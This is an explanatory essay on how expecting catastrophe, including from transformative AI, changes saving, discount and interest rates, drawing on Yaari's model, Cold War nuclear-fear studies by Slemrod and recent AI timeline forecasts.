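# How belief in imminent catastrophe changes saving, risk-taking and ethics

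## What a short future means and how its effects can be studied

People who believe that a catastrophe is near may save less, take bigger risks and weigh their duties to others differently. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have each studied some of these effects, mostly in people who feared something other than artificial intelligence (AI). The subject has become more practical now that some prominent AI researchers and forecasters expect an upheaval within a few years.

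How a belief in imminent catastrophe should change a person's conduct depends on what they think is ending. A woman whose doctor gives her two years to live, a man whose church expects the world to end on a set date, and a researcher who gives AI even odds of killing everyone within ten years all have short horizons. A horizon is the stretch of future time that a person expects to have and plans for. The woman can still leave her savings to her children, and her promises to other people outlast her. The man, if he is right, can leave nothing to anyone. The researcher's position is more awkward because, by her own odds, she has an even chance of being alive in ten years and wanting a pension.

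### Four kinds of ending

The woman faces a private end, in which she dies but the world and other people carry on. The man expects a shared end, a catastrophe that kills everyone or destroys the society in which savings and promises have value. A shared end differs from many private ends happening at once because it also removes reasons for acting that a private end leaves in place.

In *Death and the Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler uses a thought experiment to separate the end of humanity from one's own early death. You will live out your natural span, but thirty days after your death the earth and everyone on it will be destroyed. Scheffler asks whether scientists would still look for a cure for cancer and whether couples would still want children. He expects people to lose much of their commitment to their projects, and concludes that in some respects the existence of people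 not yet born matters more to us than our own survival. In *The Importance of the Afterlife. Seriously*, he observes that most of us never notice this because we take it for granted that others will live on after us. One can doubt how much the thought experiment proves, since some of the dismay may come from the violence of the ending rather than the lack of successors, and a reader's guess about how people would feel is weak evidence of what they would do. Still, it gives a good reason not to assume that results about dying patients apply to people who fear extinction.

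A survivable catastrophe is a severe disruption, such as a long failure of the power grid or a limited war, after which people are still alive and need resources. Expecting one can increase saving, whereas expecting a shared end can reduce it. Someone who expects six months without shops has reason to stock up, and economists call money or goods set aside for a bad period precautionary saving. The form of saving matters because tinned food and fuel may hold their value when a bank balance does not.

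The remaining possibility is a transformation that leaves people alive but changes what money is worth to them. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, might make most people far richer. A person who expects to be rich in 2035 has little reason to save in 2027. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that under standard theory the prospect of such wealth and the prospect of extinction would both raise real interest rates. As Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) explains, people who expect to be rich want to borrow against their future wealth, while people who expect to die want to spend what they have. Lenders then demand a higher return.

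That conclusion depends on who gets the new wealth. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models an economy in which automation moves income from workers to whoever controls the AI systems. How much AI labour a household controls depends on its wealth when the AI is invented, so households have a reason to save more beforehand. In a later model by Maresca, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11% a year. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work.) So even the direction of the effect is disputed for a transformation, though it is fairly clear for a shared end that nobody can prevent.

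The researcher with even odds probably has several of these endings in mind. She may think AI could kill everyone, make everyone rich, or make its owners rich and leave her unemployable, and each possibility would be a reason to save a different amount.

### From a forecast to a yearly risk

Comparing such people requires two rates. The discount rate is how much less weight a person gives a benefit for each year it is delayed. At 3% a year, $103 next year counts for as much as $100 today. The hazard rate is the chance per year that the end comes, given that it has not come yet. The discount rate reflects impatience and the hazard rate reflects beliefs about the world, but both make later benefits count for less. If a person chooses $100 now over $110 next year, an observer cannot tell from that choice alone whether it reflects impatience or a belief that the end may come first.

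Forecasts usually come as a probability over a period, and turning one into a hazard rate takes one line of algebra. If the hazard rate *h* stays constant, the chance that the end has not come after *t* years is e^(−*ht*). For a 50% chance of the end within ten years, set e^(−10*h*) = 0.5, which gives *h* = ln 2 ÷ 10, or about 6.9% a year. For a 10% chance within ten years, *h* = −ln 0.9 ÷ 10, or about 1.1%. Dividing 50% by ten would give 5%, which is too low, because the risk in the ninth year falls only on a world that has got through the first eight. (Strictly, 6.9% is a continuous rate. The chance that the end comes within any one calendar year is 6.7%.)

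| Chance of the end within ten years | Hazard rate | Chance of reaching year 5 | Year 20 | Year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.9% a year | 71% | 25% | 6% |
| 10% | 1.1% a year | 95% | 81% | 66% |

The last column is the relevant one for a thirty-year-old thinking about retirement. At a 10% risk of catastrophe per decade, they will probably live to collect a pension and be able to spend it. At 50% they probably will not, though they will probably still need money five years from now.

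Assuming a constant hazard rate simplifies the analysis but fits AI forecasts badly. If a person expects the crisis between 2027 and 2030, their perceived hazard rate climbs steeply and then drops, and reaching 2032 unharmed would lead them to expect a much longer life. Groups that set a date are the extreme case, because they expect almost no risk before that day and near-certain catastrophe on it.

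Some alarming statements also imply only a small risk in the coming year. Matthew Billet and colleagues surveyed more than 3,400 people in the United States and Canada, and nearly a third of their national sample of 1,409 Americans said that the world will end within their lifetime, according to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*. If one of them is certain of this, has forty years left and thinks every year equally likely, the risk in the coming year is 2.5%, well below that of the researcher who gives humanity an even chance.

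### A shorter future and higher stakes

Belief in a coming catastrophe can change behavior in two distinct ways. First, it shortens the future a person expects. Later benefits may never arrive, so the person moves pleasures forward and puts off burdens. Second, it raises the stakes. An act that could lower the chance of the catastrophe even slightly becomes very valuable, and a person may reasonably give up a great deal for it.

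*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value people place on avoiding other risks of death, which implies that avoiding a 1% risk of dying is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. If the danger comes within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of national income a year on reducing it, depending on how well the spending works. Most versions of Jones's fuller model justify at least 1% a year, even without counting the welfare of future generations.

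The two routes can give the same person reasons to act in opposite ways. Someone might take a long holiday now because the future is shorter, or cancel it to work because the stakes are higher. The two routes can also have the same effect on savings. If one person empties a savings account to travel and another does so to fund safety research, a study that records only the balance will count both as the same response.

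Higher stakes give people a reason to act only if they think acting can help. Billet's team therefore asked people how soon they expect the end, whether humans or divine forces will cause it, how much influence they themselves have over it, and whether it will be good or bad. Americans who thought the end was near and that humans would cause it saw greater risk in threats such as climate change and nuclear conflict, and supported more extreme action against them. Those who thought divine forces were in control were less likely to support prevention. These are correlations, and people who already want drastic climate policy may find it natural to say that humans are bringing on the end. But they suggest that asking only how soon people expect the end will group together respondents who behave quite differently.

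### Why the evidence is hard to get

People may not believe what they tell a survey, since someone can say that the world will end within their lifetime and still sign a thirty-year mortgage. Decisions that would hurt them if they were wrong are more convincing evidence, such as the AI safety researcher Nate Soares's decision not to pay into a retirement account. But a study that infers belief from low saving cannot then test whether belief lowers saving, so it needs a separate measure of belief. When a prophecy has a date, researchers can offer believers a choice between a small sum before that date and a larger one after it, as economists did with followers of the radio preacher Harold Camping. Making the same offer to a comparison group with ordinary beliefs separates the effect of the prophecy from impatience.

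People who expect disaster may already differ from those who don't. Anxious people may save little because they earn less or find money frightening to think about, and they may also be quicker to believe that the end is near. Fear and saving would then be correlated even if fear had no effect on saving. Following the same people for years as their fears rise and fall removes the influence of stable traits such as temperament, but not of events that affect both fear and saving. Losing a job, for example, can make a person gloomier and poorer in the same month. Studying responses to sudden public news, such as a military crisis, reduces this problem because the news reaches calm and anxious people alike, although it may also change taxes, prices and wages.

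People with a fatal illness really do believe they have little time left, so researchers can study how that belief affects behavior. But illness also reduces income and energy, and a patient who stops saving may have nothing left to save. Genetic testing partly solves this problem. A child of a parent with Huntington disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder, has a 50 percent chance of carrying the gene, and a test can detect it years before symptoms appear. Researchers can therefore compare people who are equally healthy but expect lives of very different length. This design is about as good as the subject allows, but it only covers people who expect their own early death, not those who expect a catastrophe that affects everyone.

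Researchers cannot make people believe that the world is ending, and should not try, but they can shorten the future within a game. They can randomly assign some players to a game with a known last round and others to a game with, say, a one in ten chance of stopping after each round, which is the game's hazard rate. Random assignment removes the anxious-person problem because players' anxiety does not affect which game they are assigned. The limitation is that only the game ends, and players take their money home to the same bills and relationships as before.

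The expected AI catastrophe does not closely resemble any of these cases. It has no fixed date, its believers mostly assign it a probability rather than treat it as certain, and it comes with a chance of great wealth. According to Chow and colleagues, both hope and dread would lead people to save less, so researchers could tell the two apart only by asking people for their reasons. Agreement between studies with different flaws therefore matters more here than the size of the effect in any one study.

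### How soon people expected transformative AI in late 2026

Short AI timelines are the expectation that transformative AI will arrive within a few years. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes several events that a timeline might predict: an AI system with a given ability, a visible effect on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, an open takeover by AI, and the death of every person. Only the last is clearly an end for everyone. Estimating anyone's chance of survival from a forecast of the first also requires an estimate of how likely the system, once built, is to kill everyone.

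In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the shortest timeline among the leading forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without it. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. An estimate by the evaluation organisation METR influenced them most. It suggested that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one they now inferred.

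Others moved in the same direction, but less far. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, dropped an earlier guess of at least most of a decade and now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, paraphrases Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, as thinking that racing ahead at full speed carries a 50% chance of a disastrous outcome. As paraphrased, the figure has no end date and depends on a policy, so it cannot be converted into a hazard rate.

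Many informed people expect a longer wait. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR's finding concerns only the automation of AI research. It leaves open whether automated researchers would soon master other fields, where progress may have to wait for data from outside the laboratory. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation published by Patel (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, put the chance of the same explosion above 50%. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the average forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus in February 2026 was a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033.

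The longest AGI timelines come from a large panel of experts who answered in April and May 2026, before METR's report. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives their median forecast as an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, they expect it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying the 80% by the 25% gives very roughly a one in five chance by 2039. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone soon after it arrives. The risk of everyone dying this way by 2039 is then about 2%, or a hazard rate of about 0.16% a year. The researcher who sees even odds of catastrophe within ten years is planning around a yearly risk more than forty times as high.

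## How much less a person should save when the future may not come

The researcher who plans around a yearly risk of 6.9% has more reason to spend now than someone whose hazard rate is 0.16%. *Optimal Retirement Consumption with a Stochastic Force of Mortality* (Huang, Milevsky and Salisbury, 2012) traces this intuition to the economist Irving Fisher, who in 1930 imagined an ageing man wondering, "instead of piling up for the remote future, why shouldn't I enjoy myself". *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (Yaari, 1965) gave economists the standard way to work out how much more to spend. Earlier models of saving assumed that people knew when they would die. Yaari made the date uncertain and showed that a person should add their hazard rate to their discount rate, then plan as any impatient person would.

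### From a yearly risk to a spending plan

Suppose a woman puts off spending a dollar for a year. The dollar earns interest at a rate *r*, so she gets back slightly more than she gave up. She then marks the result down twice, by her discount rate *ρ* (rho) because she is impatient, and by the hazard rate *h* because she may not be there to spend it. If *r* is larger than *ρ* and *h* together, waiting pays, and she should move some spending from this year to next. She should not move all of it, because the more she spends in a year, the less each further dollar adds. The best plan is the one in which her spending changes each year by

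growth = (*r* − *ρ* − *h*) / *θ*

Here *r* is the interest rate after inflation, and *θ* (theta) measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as she spends more. Doubling her spending halves that value if *θ* is 1 and cuts it to an eighth if *θ* is 3. A person with a high *θ* strongly dislikes lean years, so she keeps her spending fairly level whatever the interest rate and the risk.

With an interest rate of 4%, a discount rate of 1%, a *θ* of 1 and no hazard, planned spending grows by 3% a year and is about 35% higher after ten years. With the researcher's hazard rate of 6.9%, it shrinks by 3.9% a year and is about 32% lower after ten years, if she is still alive. A 10% risk per decade, or 1.1% a year, only slows the growth to 1.9%. A hazard rate of 0.16% a year hardly changes the plan.

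The formula gives the rate at which planned spending changes over time, and the budget then determines its starting level. A person with a fixed sum who plans to spend less later spends more now, and so saves less. Huang and colleagues consider a 65-year-old with $100 of savings, no pension and a 5% chance of living to 100. They set the interest rate equal to the discount rate, so that spending would stay flat without the risk of death. With a *θ* of 4, the retiree spends $4.61 in the first year and plans to spend $2.18 in the year after turning 100. With a *θ* of 1, planned spending would fall in proportion to the odds of survival, reaching a twentieth of its starting level by age 100. Raising *θ* to 8 cuts the first year's spending to $4.12, because a more cautious retiree keeps more in case of a long life.

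### Providing for the world in which nothing happens

The role of caution is easier to see in a case with only two periods, now and later. A saver divides a fixed sum between them, with no interest and no impatience. With probability *p*, the end comes before the second period and her savings are worthless to her. She should save until the value of one more dollar later, multiplied by the chance 1 − *p* that she gets to spend it, falls to the value of a dollar now. If *θ* is 1, which economists call logarithmic utility, she should plan to spend 1 − *p* times as much later as now, which means saving a share (1 − *p*)/(2 − *p*) of the sum. For other values of *θ*, later spending is (1 − *p*)^(1/*θ*) times present spending.

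| Chance that the end comes first | Share saved if *θ* = 1 | Share saved if *θ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 47% | 49% |
| 50% | 33% | 44% |
| 90% | 9% | 32% |

If the chance of catastrophe is 50%, the more cautious saver barely cuts her saving, and at 90% she still saves almost a third of her money. Her savings matter to her only if the world survives, but having almost no money then would be so bad that she saves for that possibility even when its chance is only one in ten.

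How far a believer should cut back therefore depends heavily on *θ*, and economists disagree about its value. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the UK Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) put the most likely range for the UK at 1 to 1.5 and recommended 1.25. At that value, the saver keeps 36% at a 50% risk of catastrophe and 14% at a 90% risk. Huang and colleagues use 4 and 8 in their retirement examples, and at those values a believer would cut back much less.

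The two-period case also gives the danger a large effect, because half of life comes after it and the other half passes in a single step. In a longer example, a woman has forty years ahead of her and $2 million to spend, which is $50,000 a year. She learns that there is an even chance of the world ending in exactly ten years, and no danger at any other time. With no interest, no impatience and a *θ* of 1, she should spend $80,000 a year for ten years and, if the world survives, $40,000 a year after that. She would reach the dangerous date with $1.2 million. If she ignored the forecast, she would have $1.5 million. With a *θ* of 3, she should spend about $59,000 a year before the date and $47,000 a year after it.

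She gains little by changing her plan. With a *θ* of 1, the new plan is worth as much to her as spending 5.6% more in every year she lives. With a *θ* of 3, the figure is under 2%. So a person can sincerely believe in an even chance of catastrophe and lose little by leaving her finances alone. She might not be able to follow the new plan anyway, because much of a young person's $2 million is future salary, and banks will lend only a limited amount against it.

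### Heirs and annuities

These examples assume that savings are wasted if the end comes before they are spent. That is often wrong when only the saver dies, because the saver can insure against living longer than expected and can leave money to other people.

An annuity is a contract that turns a lump sum into an income for life. Suppose a hundred people each pay in $100 and each has an independent 50% chance of dying before the payout. About fifty survive and collect $200 each. In Yaari's model, a fair annuity pays the interest rate plus the hazard rate *h*, so *h* cancels out of the formula and the buyer's spending changes over time at the same rate as if she could not die. In the two-period case with even odds of survival and a *θ* of 1, she still saves a third of her money, but has two thirds to spend if she lives. According to *Swimming with Wealthy Sharks* (2018), Yaari proved that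 someone who does not want to leave a bequest should put everything into annuities.

Someone who needs money sooner could take the opposite side of the contract. *On Uncertain Lifetimes* describes a "negative annuity", in which a person receives a dollar now and repays more than a dollar later, but only if she survives.

Real annuities are less attractive than Yaari's. Insurers set prices from the death rates of the whole population, as *Optimal Annuitization Time under a Mortality Shock* (2026) notes, so a woman whose doctor gives her two years would pay for decades of income she does not expect to collect. Annuities also usually leave nothing at death, which puts off people who want to provide for a family. Ordinary savings are useful to them whether they live or die. A mother who cares as much about her children's spending as about her own may have no reason to save less after a fatal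 diagnosis.

In theory, a shorter life can call for either more or less saving, even for someone with no heirs, as Baranov and Kohler explain in *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment*. A person who no longer expects to grow old can stop saving for old age but may need money for illness and a funeral. If illness will also shorten her working life, she has fewer years to earn that money.

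An annuity can't pay survivors extra when a catastrophe would kill everyone at once, because the extra money comes from members who die while others live. If a hundred people each pay in $100 and the catastrophe either kills or spares them all, the insurer has only $100 for each person if they survive. Slemrod (1982), in *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*, therefore left such contracts out when he applied the model to nuclear war. An ordinary loan does become somewhat like a negative annuity, because the borrower won't have to repay it if the catastrophe happens. But a lender who shares the borrower's fears will charge a higher interest rate to cover that risk.

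Extinction, unlike a private death, also kills a person's heirs. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares a selfish person with one who values the spending of her whole family line. Suppose that private death and human extinction each have a 2% chance of happening in a given year. The selfish person discounts the future at about 4% a year because either event would end her own spending. If births keep the family's size constant, the family-minded person discounts at only 2%, since a relative will enjoy whatever she does not live to spend. Raising the risk of extinction by five percentage points raises both people's discount rates by that amount, whereas the same increase in the risk of private death raises only the selfish person's rate, as long as births still replace deaths.

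If that is right, studies of fatal diagnoses will tend to understate how strongly parents should react to a catastrophe that would kill their children too. Growiec and Prettner also consider a person who values descendants by the genes they carry. A child carries only half a parent's genes, so one birth does not fully make up for one death, and the risk of individual death still matters somewhat.

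Growiec and Prettner also argue that acknowledging the risk of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it, because impatient people invest less in everything. In their model, though, the risk is fixed, so nobody can lower it by spending money. A person who could would weigh the cost against everything she stands to lose, which is how Jones arrives at such large sums for AI safety. Growiec and Prettner make an exception for measures that people believe will work. Their argument is more convincing for slow projects, which bring benefits only if the world lasts long enough to finish them.

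### Catastrophes that people live through

A catastrophe that people survive can instead increase saving. Suppose a man earns $100 now and expects to earn $100 later, again with no interest, no impatience and a *θ* of 1. With no danger, he has no reason to save. If there is a 10% chance of a disaster that cuts his later earnings to $20 but leaves his savings intact, he should save about $11. If he knew he would earn $92 later, the average of the two outcomes, he should save only $4. The other $7 is precautionary saving, which he does because a dollar is worth much more to him if the disaster happens.

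If the same 10% is the chance that everyone dies together, he should borrow about $5. He should borrow about the same amount if the disaster spares him but wipes out all savings and debts, because money he puts in the bank won't help him in the year he needs it. His beliefs about banks, currencies and property rights after the disaster can therefore matter as much as his beliefs about how likely it is.

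The UK government has had trouble separating these cases in its own planning. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the guidance for appraising public projects, adds 1% a year for catastrophic risk to 0.5% for impatience. The government concludes, as Yaari's model would suggest, that a higher allowance for catastrophic risk means society should consume more in the near term. But Freeman and Groom found that the 1% mixes existential risk, individual deaths and projects becoming obsolete, in unspecified amounts. They recommended taking half a percentage point off the basic rate for rare disasters that society survives, because people have a strong reason to save for them. They would keep the 1%, but use it to account for most public projects bringing the smallest benefits when the country is poor.

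Projects that bring benefits in a disaster, such as pandemic preparations, would have a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%. A £100 benefit in thirty years would then be worth £64 today rather than £41.

### What the model leaves out

Yaari's saver acts on a settled view of the risk. Growiec and Prettner show that if a prophecy sets a date, the risk of extinction no longer affects the discount rate. The prophecy gives a believer no reason to prefer spending this year to spending next year if both fall before the date. She has fewer years to pay for, so with $100,000 and five years left, she would spend $20,000 a year and then have nothing.

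People who follow AI also expect to change their minds as news comes in. Huang and colleagues study savers whose own risk of death shifts unpredictably and who can adjust their spending as they learn. If *θ* is above 1, such a saver initially spends slightly more than someone with the same odds of survival who expects no news, because she can cut back later if she turns out to be safer than she feared. If *θ* is below 1, she initially spends slightly less. The differences were small in their numerical examples, so expecting news gives little reason to delay a decision, at least when the risk is only to the saver's own life. The model also takes the interest rate and future income as given, which is a serious omission if AI may change what wealth is worth.

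Habits are also a reason to raise spending by less, because someone who has lived on $80,000 a year for a decade may find $40,000 harder to bear than someone who never had more. *Habit Formation, Labor Supply, and the Dynamics of Retirement and Annuitization* (2026) includes habits in a model of retirement, and workers in the model still save less when they face a high risk of early death. They also work less. Defaults are harder to include, because an employee whose company enrols her in a pension keeps saving at the rate the company chose until she fills in a form, whatever she believes about the future.

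The model also leaves out regret. If the woman with $2 million spends $80,000 a year and the world survives, her leaner decades count in the model as the result of a sensible bet. She and her family may not see it that way. If she can foresee their reproaches and her own, she has a reason to save more than the formula implies.

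## Nuclear fear, national saving and what bond markets say about AI

If people who expect a catastrophe save less, then a fear shared by half a country should lower that country's saving. The Cold War is the best test of this, because pollsters regularly asked people about war while governments measured saving. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) cites Gallup polls in which 52% of Americans at the end of 1983 put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or higher. By 1989 only 29% did. Taken literally, the 1983 answers mean that about half of Americans thought a world war at least as likely as the researcher with a 6.9% hazard rate thinks an AI catastrophe is.

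In a 1963 Gallup poll that Slemrod cites, 89% of Americans rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war at 50–50 or worse. A woman who saw a 50% chance of war within ten years, and a 50% chance of surviving it, would put her hazard rate of death from war at about 2.9% a year. People therefore feared something close to everyone dying together, although some would have expected survivors who needed food and fuel. One important difference from the AI case is that nobody thought a nuclear war might make them rich.

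### The Doomsday Clock and American saving

The economist Joel Slemrod looked for the effect in US figures for 1948 to 1979. Pollsters had not asked the same question about war throughout those years, so he used the Doomsday Clock. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets the Clock to show how near its editors think the world is to nuclear war, which midnight represents. The Clock stood at two minutes to midnight in the later 1950s, after both superpowers had developed the hydrogen bomb, and at twelve minutes in the mid-1960s, after a treaty banned most nuclear tests.

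Slemrod first used income, wealth and unemployment to explain the annual private saving rate, which counts profits kept by companies as well as household saving. He then added the Doomsday Clock. A move from twelve to two minutes before midnight was associated with a saving rate 1.7 percentage points lower; the average rate was 10.2%. *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1986) added a measure of how much the press wrote about nuclear war and again found a large effect.

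Slemrod checked whether 1.7 points was a plausible size using a two-period model much like the one above, with periods of about thirty years. In that model, if *θ* is 2 and the chance of war before the second period rises by ten percentage points, people should cut their saving rate by about two points. Other reasonable assumptions gave answers from 0.4 to 6.2 points. The estimate is therefore consistent with the model, but a much smaller or larger one would have been too.

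The bigger worry is that the Clock moved only eight times in the 32 years of data. Slemrod argued that such a crude measure probably hides part of the true effect. That may be right, but it also leaves few separate episodes to learn from, and other things happened in each one. In 1974, for example, the editors moved the Clock towards midnight just after the oil price had shot up. Saving declined over the following years, and because Slemrod's equation does not include inflation, that decline can show up as an effect of the Clock.

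Two series that both drift slowly can also move together by chance. One warning sign is that the errors in Slemrod's basic equations tended to resemble those of the year before. When he corrected for this pattern, the estimates hardly changed, but the version using a five-year average of the Clock no longer met the usual 95% confidence standard.

The Clock also fitted one long stretch badly, because Americans saved no more in the 1970s than in the 1950s even though it stood further from midnight. Slemrod pointed out that a war would have killed more people by the 1970s, and built a second index that multiplied the Clock's measure of danger by the size of the Soviet arsenal. This index fitted better and implied a larger effect. With the Soviet arsenal at its 1979 size, a move from nine minutes to midnight to four would lower the saving rate by 3.9 percentage points. But the arsenal grew for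 decades, so anything else that gradually lowered saving over that period could produce a similar result.

The Clock is a poor guide to public fear. A board of experts sets it, and Slemrod noted that they seemed to prefer rare, large moves, which get more attention. The public need not have been more frightened in 1958 than in 1952 just because the board had moved the Clock.

The end of the Cold War provided a test of Slemrod's estimate. The Clock stood at three minutes to midnight in 1984. By December 1991 it had moved to seventeen, which Slemrod had arbitrarily chosen to represent no threat. At his estimate of 0.17 percentage points a minute, private saving should have risen by about 2.4 points. In the US national accounts, household saving instead fell as a share of income over the 1990s. Share prices rose and credit became easier in that decade, so saving might have fallen further if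 people had still feared war. But if that fear had been a main influence on American saving, the effect of its removal should have been easier to see.

In *Did Americans' Expectations of Nuclear War Reduce Their Savings?*, Russett and colleagues (1994) compiled a long series of public surveys about nuclear war to address the weakness of the Doomsday Clock. Using both the surveys and the Clock, they found that expecting war significantly lowered saving in "much of" the period from 1948 to 1993. Their data end before most of the 1990s decline.

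### Twenty rich countries

Comparing countries avoids the problem of having few episodes to study, because fear of war varied between countries in the same year. Slemrod (1988), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, used surveys that asked people to rate the chance of a world war in the next ten years from zero to ten. His index was the share of people with an opinion who chose five or more, averaged over 1981 to 1984. The United States had the highest index, at 54.5%, and saved 9.6% of its income, while Greece had the lowest, at 18.2%, and saved 18.9%.

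After allowing for income growth, the numbers of old and young people, public pensions, and how many older men still worked, Slemrod found that a rise of 10 percentage points in the share expecting war went with a net private saving rate 4.1 points lower. He wrote "10 percent", but his equation shows that he meant percentage points. The published version, Slemrod (1990), has nineteen countries instead of twenty and the same estimate.

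An effect of that size is hard to believe. If 10 more people in every 100 come to expect war and everyone else saves as before, each of the 10 must cut their saving by 41% of an average income to lower the national rate by 4.1 points. The woman with $2 million had reason to spend about 18% more if *θ* was 3, and 60% more only if it was 1. The share above 50% may also reflect a wider shift, with people who think war unlikely becoming a little more worried too. Slemrod got similar results using the average chance of war that people gave.

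The estimate also fails when applied to the United States over time. Between 1983 and 1989, the share of Americans who gave war at least an even chance fell by 23 points. Multiplying that by 0.41 gives a predicted rise in saving of more than nine percentage points, which would have almost doubled the rate. No such rise occurred, and household saving also fell. Perhaps saving habits follow fears that last for decades and hardly respond to changes over a few years. If so, the comparison between countries is a poor guide to what happens when a new danger appears.

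The result also depends on how much weight each country gets. Slemrod reasonably gave large countries more weight because chance matters less in them. When he weighted every country equally, the effect roughly halved and he could no longer distinguish it from zero. In his paper's raw averages, with equal weights and no other factors, the correlation between fear and saving is only about −0.19. It weakens to −0.07 without the United States and strengthens to −0.37 without Luxembourg, which had an exceptionally high saving rate of 34.5%. The result from Slemrod's full equation did still hold without the United States.

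That equation has seven numbers to estimate from only twenty countries. Without the war index, neither a country's age structure nor the generosity of its pensions predicted saving as earlier economists had reported. The failure of a well-known model on new data is a reason for caution about the next variable that appears to repair it. The equation also leaves out how easily people could borrow. Americans could get mortgages and credit cards more easily than people in many other rich countries, which could explain their low saving without any fear of nuclear war. Over 60% of Americans took "world war" in the survey question to mean a nuclear war, but Slemrod warned that the meaning might vary with country and translation.

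Slemrod reports that an earlier study by Russett and Lackey (1985) found no consistent link between fear of war and total saving in several advanced countries. But among individual Americans who saved something, the study found that those who were more afraid saved less.

### Asking the savers themselves

Surveys of individuals avoid much of this trouble because everyone in them lives under the same tax and pension laws. Russett and Slemrod ran telephone surveys of Americans in April and October 1990, asking about both war and money. The sample was small, 431 people according to Chow and colleagues. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be adding to their savings rather than drawing them down. Their saving had also changed for the worse compared with that of less fearful people, and they planned to save less relative to what they were saving already. (Chow and colleagues'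 2023 draft describes the link as positive, which reverses the finding.)

Russett and Slemrod controlled for economic, demographic and psychological differences, which should remove part of the anxious-person problem. But no list of questions captures temperament completely, and each person described their fears and their finances in the same call, so a gloomy mood that evening could have affected both sets of answers. Their study is still the most convincing Cold War evidence because it connects fear and saving in the same person. It supports the direction of the effect but gives no reason to accept that national saving falls by four points for every ten people who become afraid.

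A fall in recorded saving also cannot show on its own whether frightened people expected to survive. National accounts count tinned food as consumption, so a family that fills its cellar in case of war appears to be saving less, just like a family that spends the money on a holiday because it expects to die. Slemrod mentions bomb shelters as another possible response, though few people built them.

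Financial markets react in days instead of years, which makes it easier to match a change to a piece of news. In their review, Chow and colleagues describe two studies of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Burdekin and Siklos collected daily share prices from Canada, Mexico and the United States, and concluded that investors saw very little risk of nuclear weapons being used. Finer compared American companies and found that shares fell further when the head office was more exposed to missiles in Cuba. This comparison helps separate fear of the missiles from other bad news, which had no obvious reason to hit companies in range harder than the rest. The same method wouldn't work for an AI that kills everyone, because every company would be exposed, so economists have looked for that fear in interest rates.

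### Why fear of AI should raise interest rates

A government bond promises fixed payments, and its yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it today and holds it until the last payment. When demand for bonds grows, their prices rise and their yields fall. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that hope and dread about AI both make people less willing to lend. If they are right, long-term yields should rise.

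Yaari's spending rule shows by how much. For one saver the interest rate is fixed by the market and the rule gives her spending plan. A whole country cannot bring its spending forward in that way, because this year's output is all there is. If everyone tries, lenders become scarce and the interest rate climbs until people are content with what the economy can supply. Rearranging the rule gives the rate at which that happens:

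*r* = *ρ* + *h* + *θ* × growth

The hazard rate adds to the interest rate point for point. Taking a discount rate of 1% and a *θ* of 1, as Chow and colleagues do in their simplest example, the formula gives these rates after inflation:

| What the typical investor expects | Yearly interest rate after inflation |
|---|---|
| 1% growth, no danger | 2% |
| 1% growth, 0.16% yearly risk of extinction | 2.2% |
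| 1% growth, 6.9% yearly risk of extinction | 8.9% |
| 30% growth, no danger | 31% |

At the end of 2022, the real ten-year interest rate in the United States was 1.6%. In 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that markets were "decisively rejecting" the idea that transformative AI would arrive within ten years. In an interview recorded in March 2026, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin discussed why interest rates did not yet reflect Silicon Valley's hopes for growth.

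Chow and colleagues have some evidence that expecting faster growth raises interest rates. Using forecasts from 89 countries, they found that when economists expected one percentage point more growth over ten years, the real interest rate was typically about half a point higher. Expected growth explained only a small part of the differences in rates. For the claim that expecting extinction also raises rates, they rely on theory, studies of people facing their own deaths, and the nuclear research. In theory, the extinction claim is the stronger of the two. If people care mainly about how they compare with their neighbours, or if new products keep giving them something to want, growth that makes everyone richer need not raise rates, but a higher chance of death still would.

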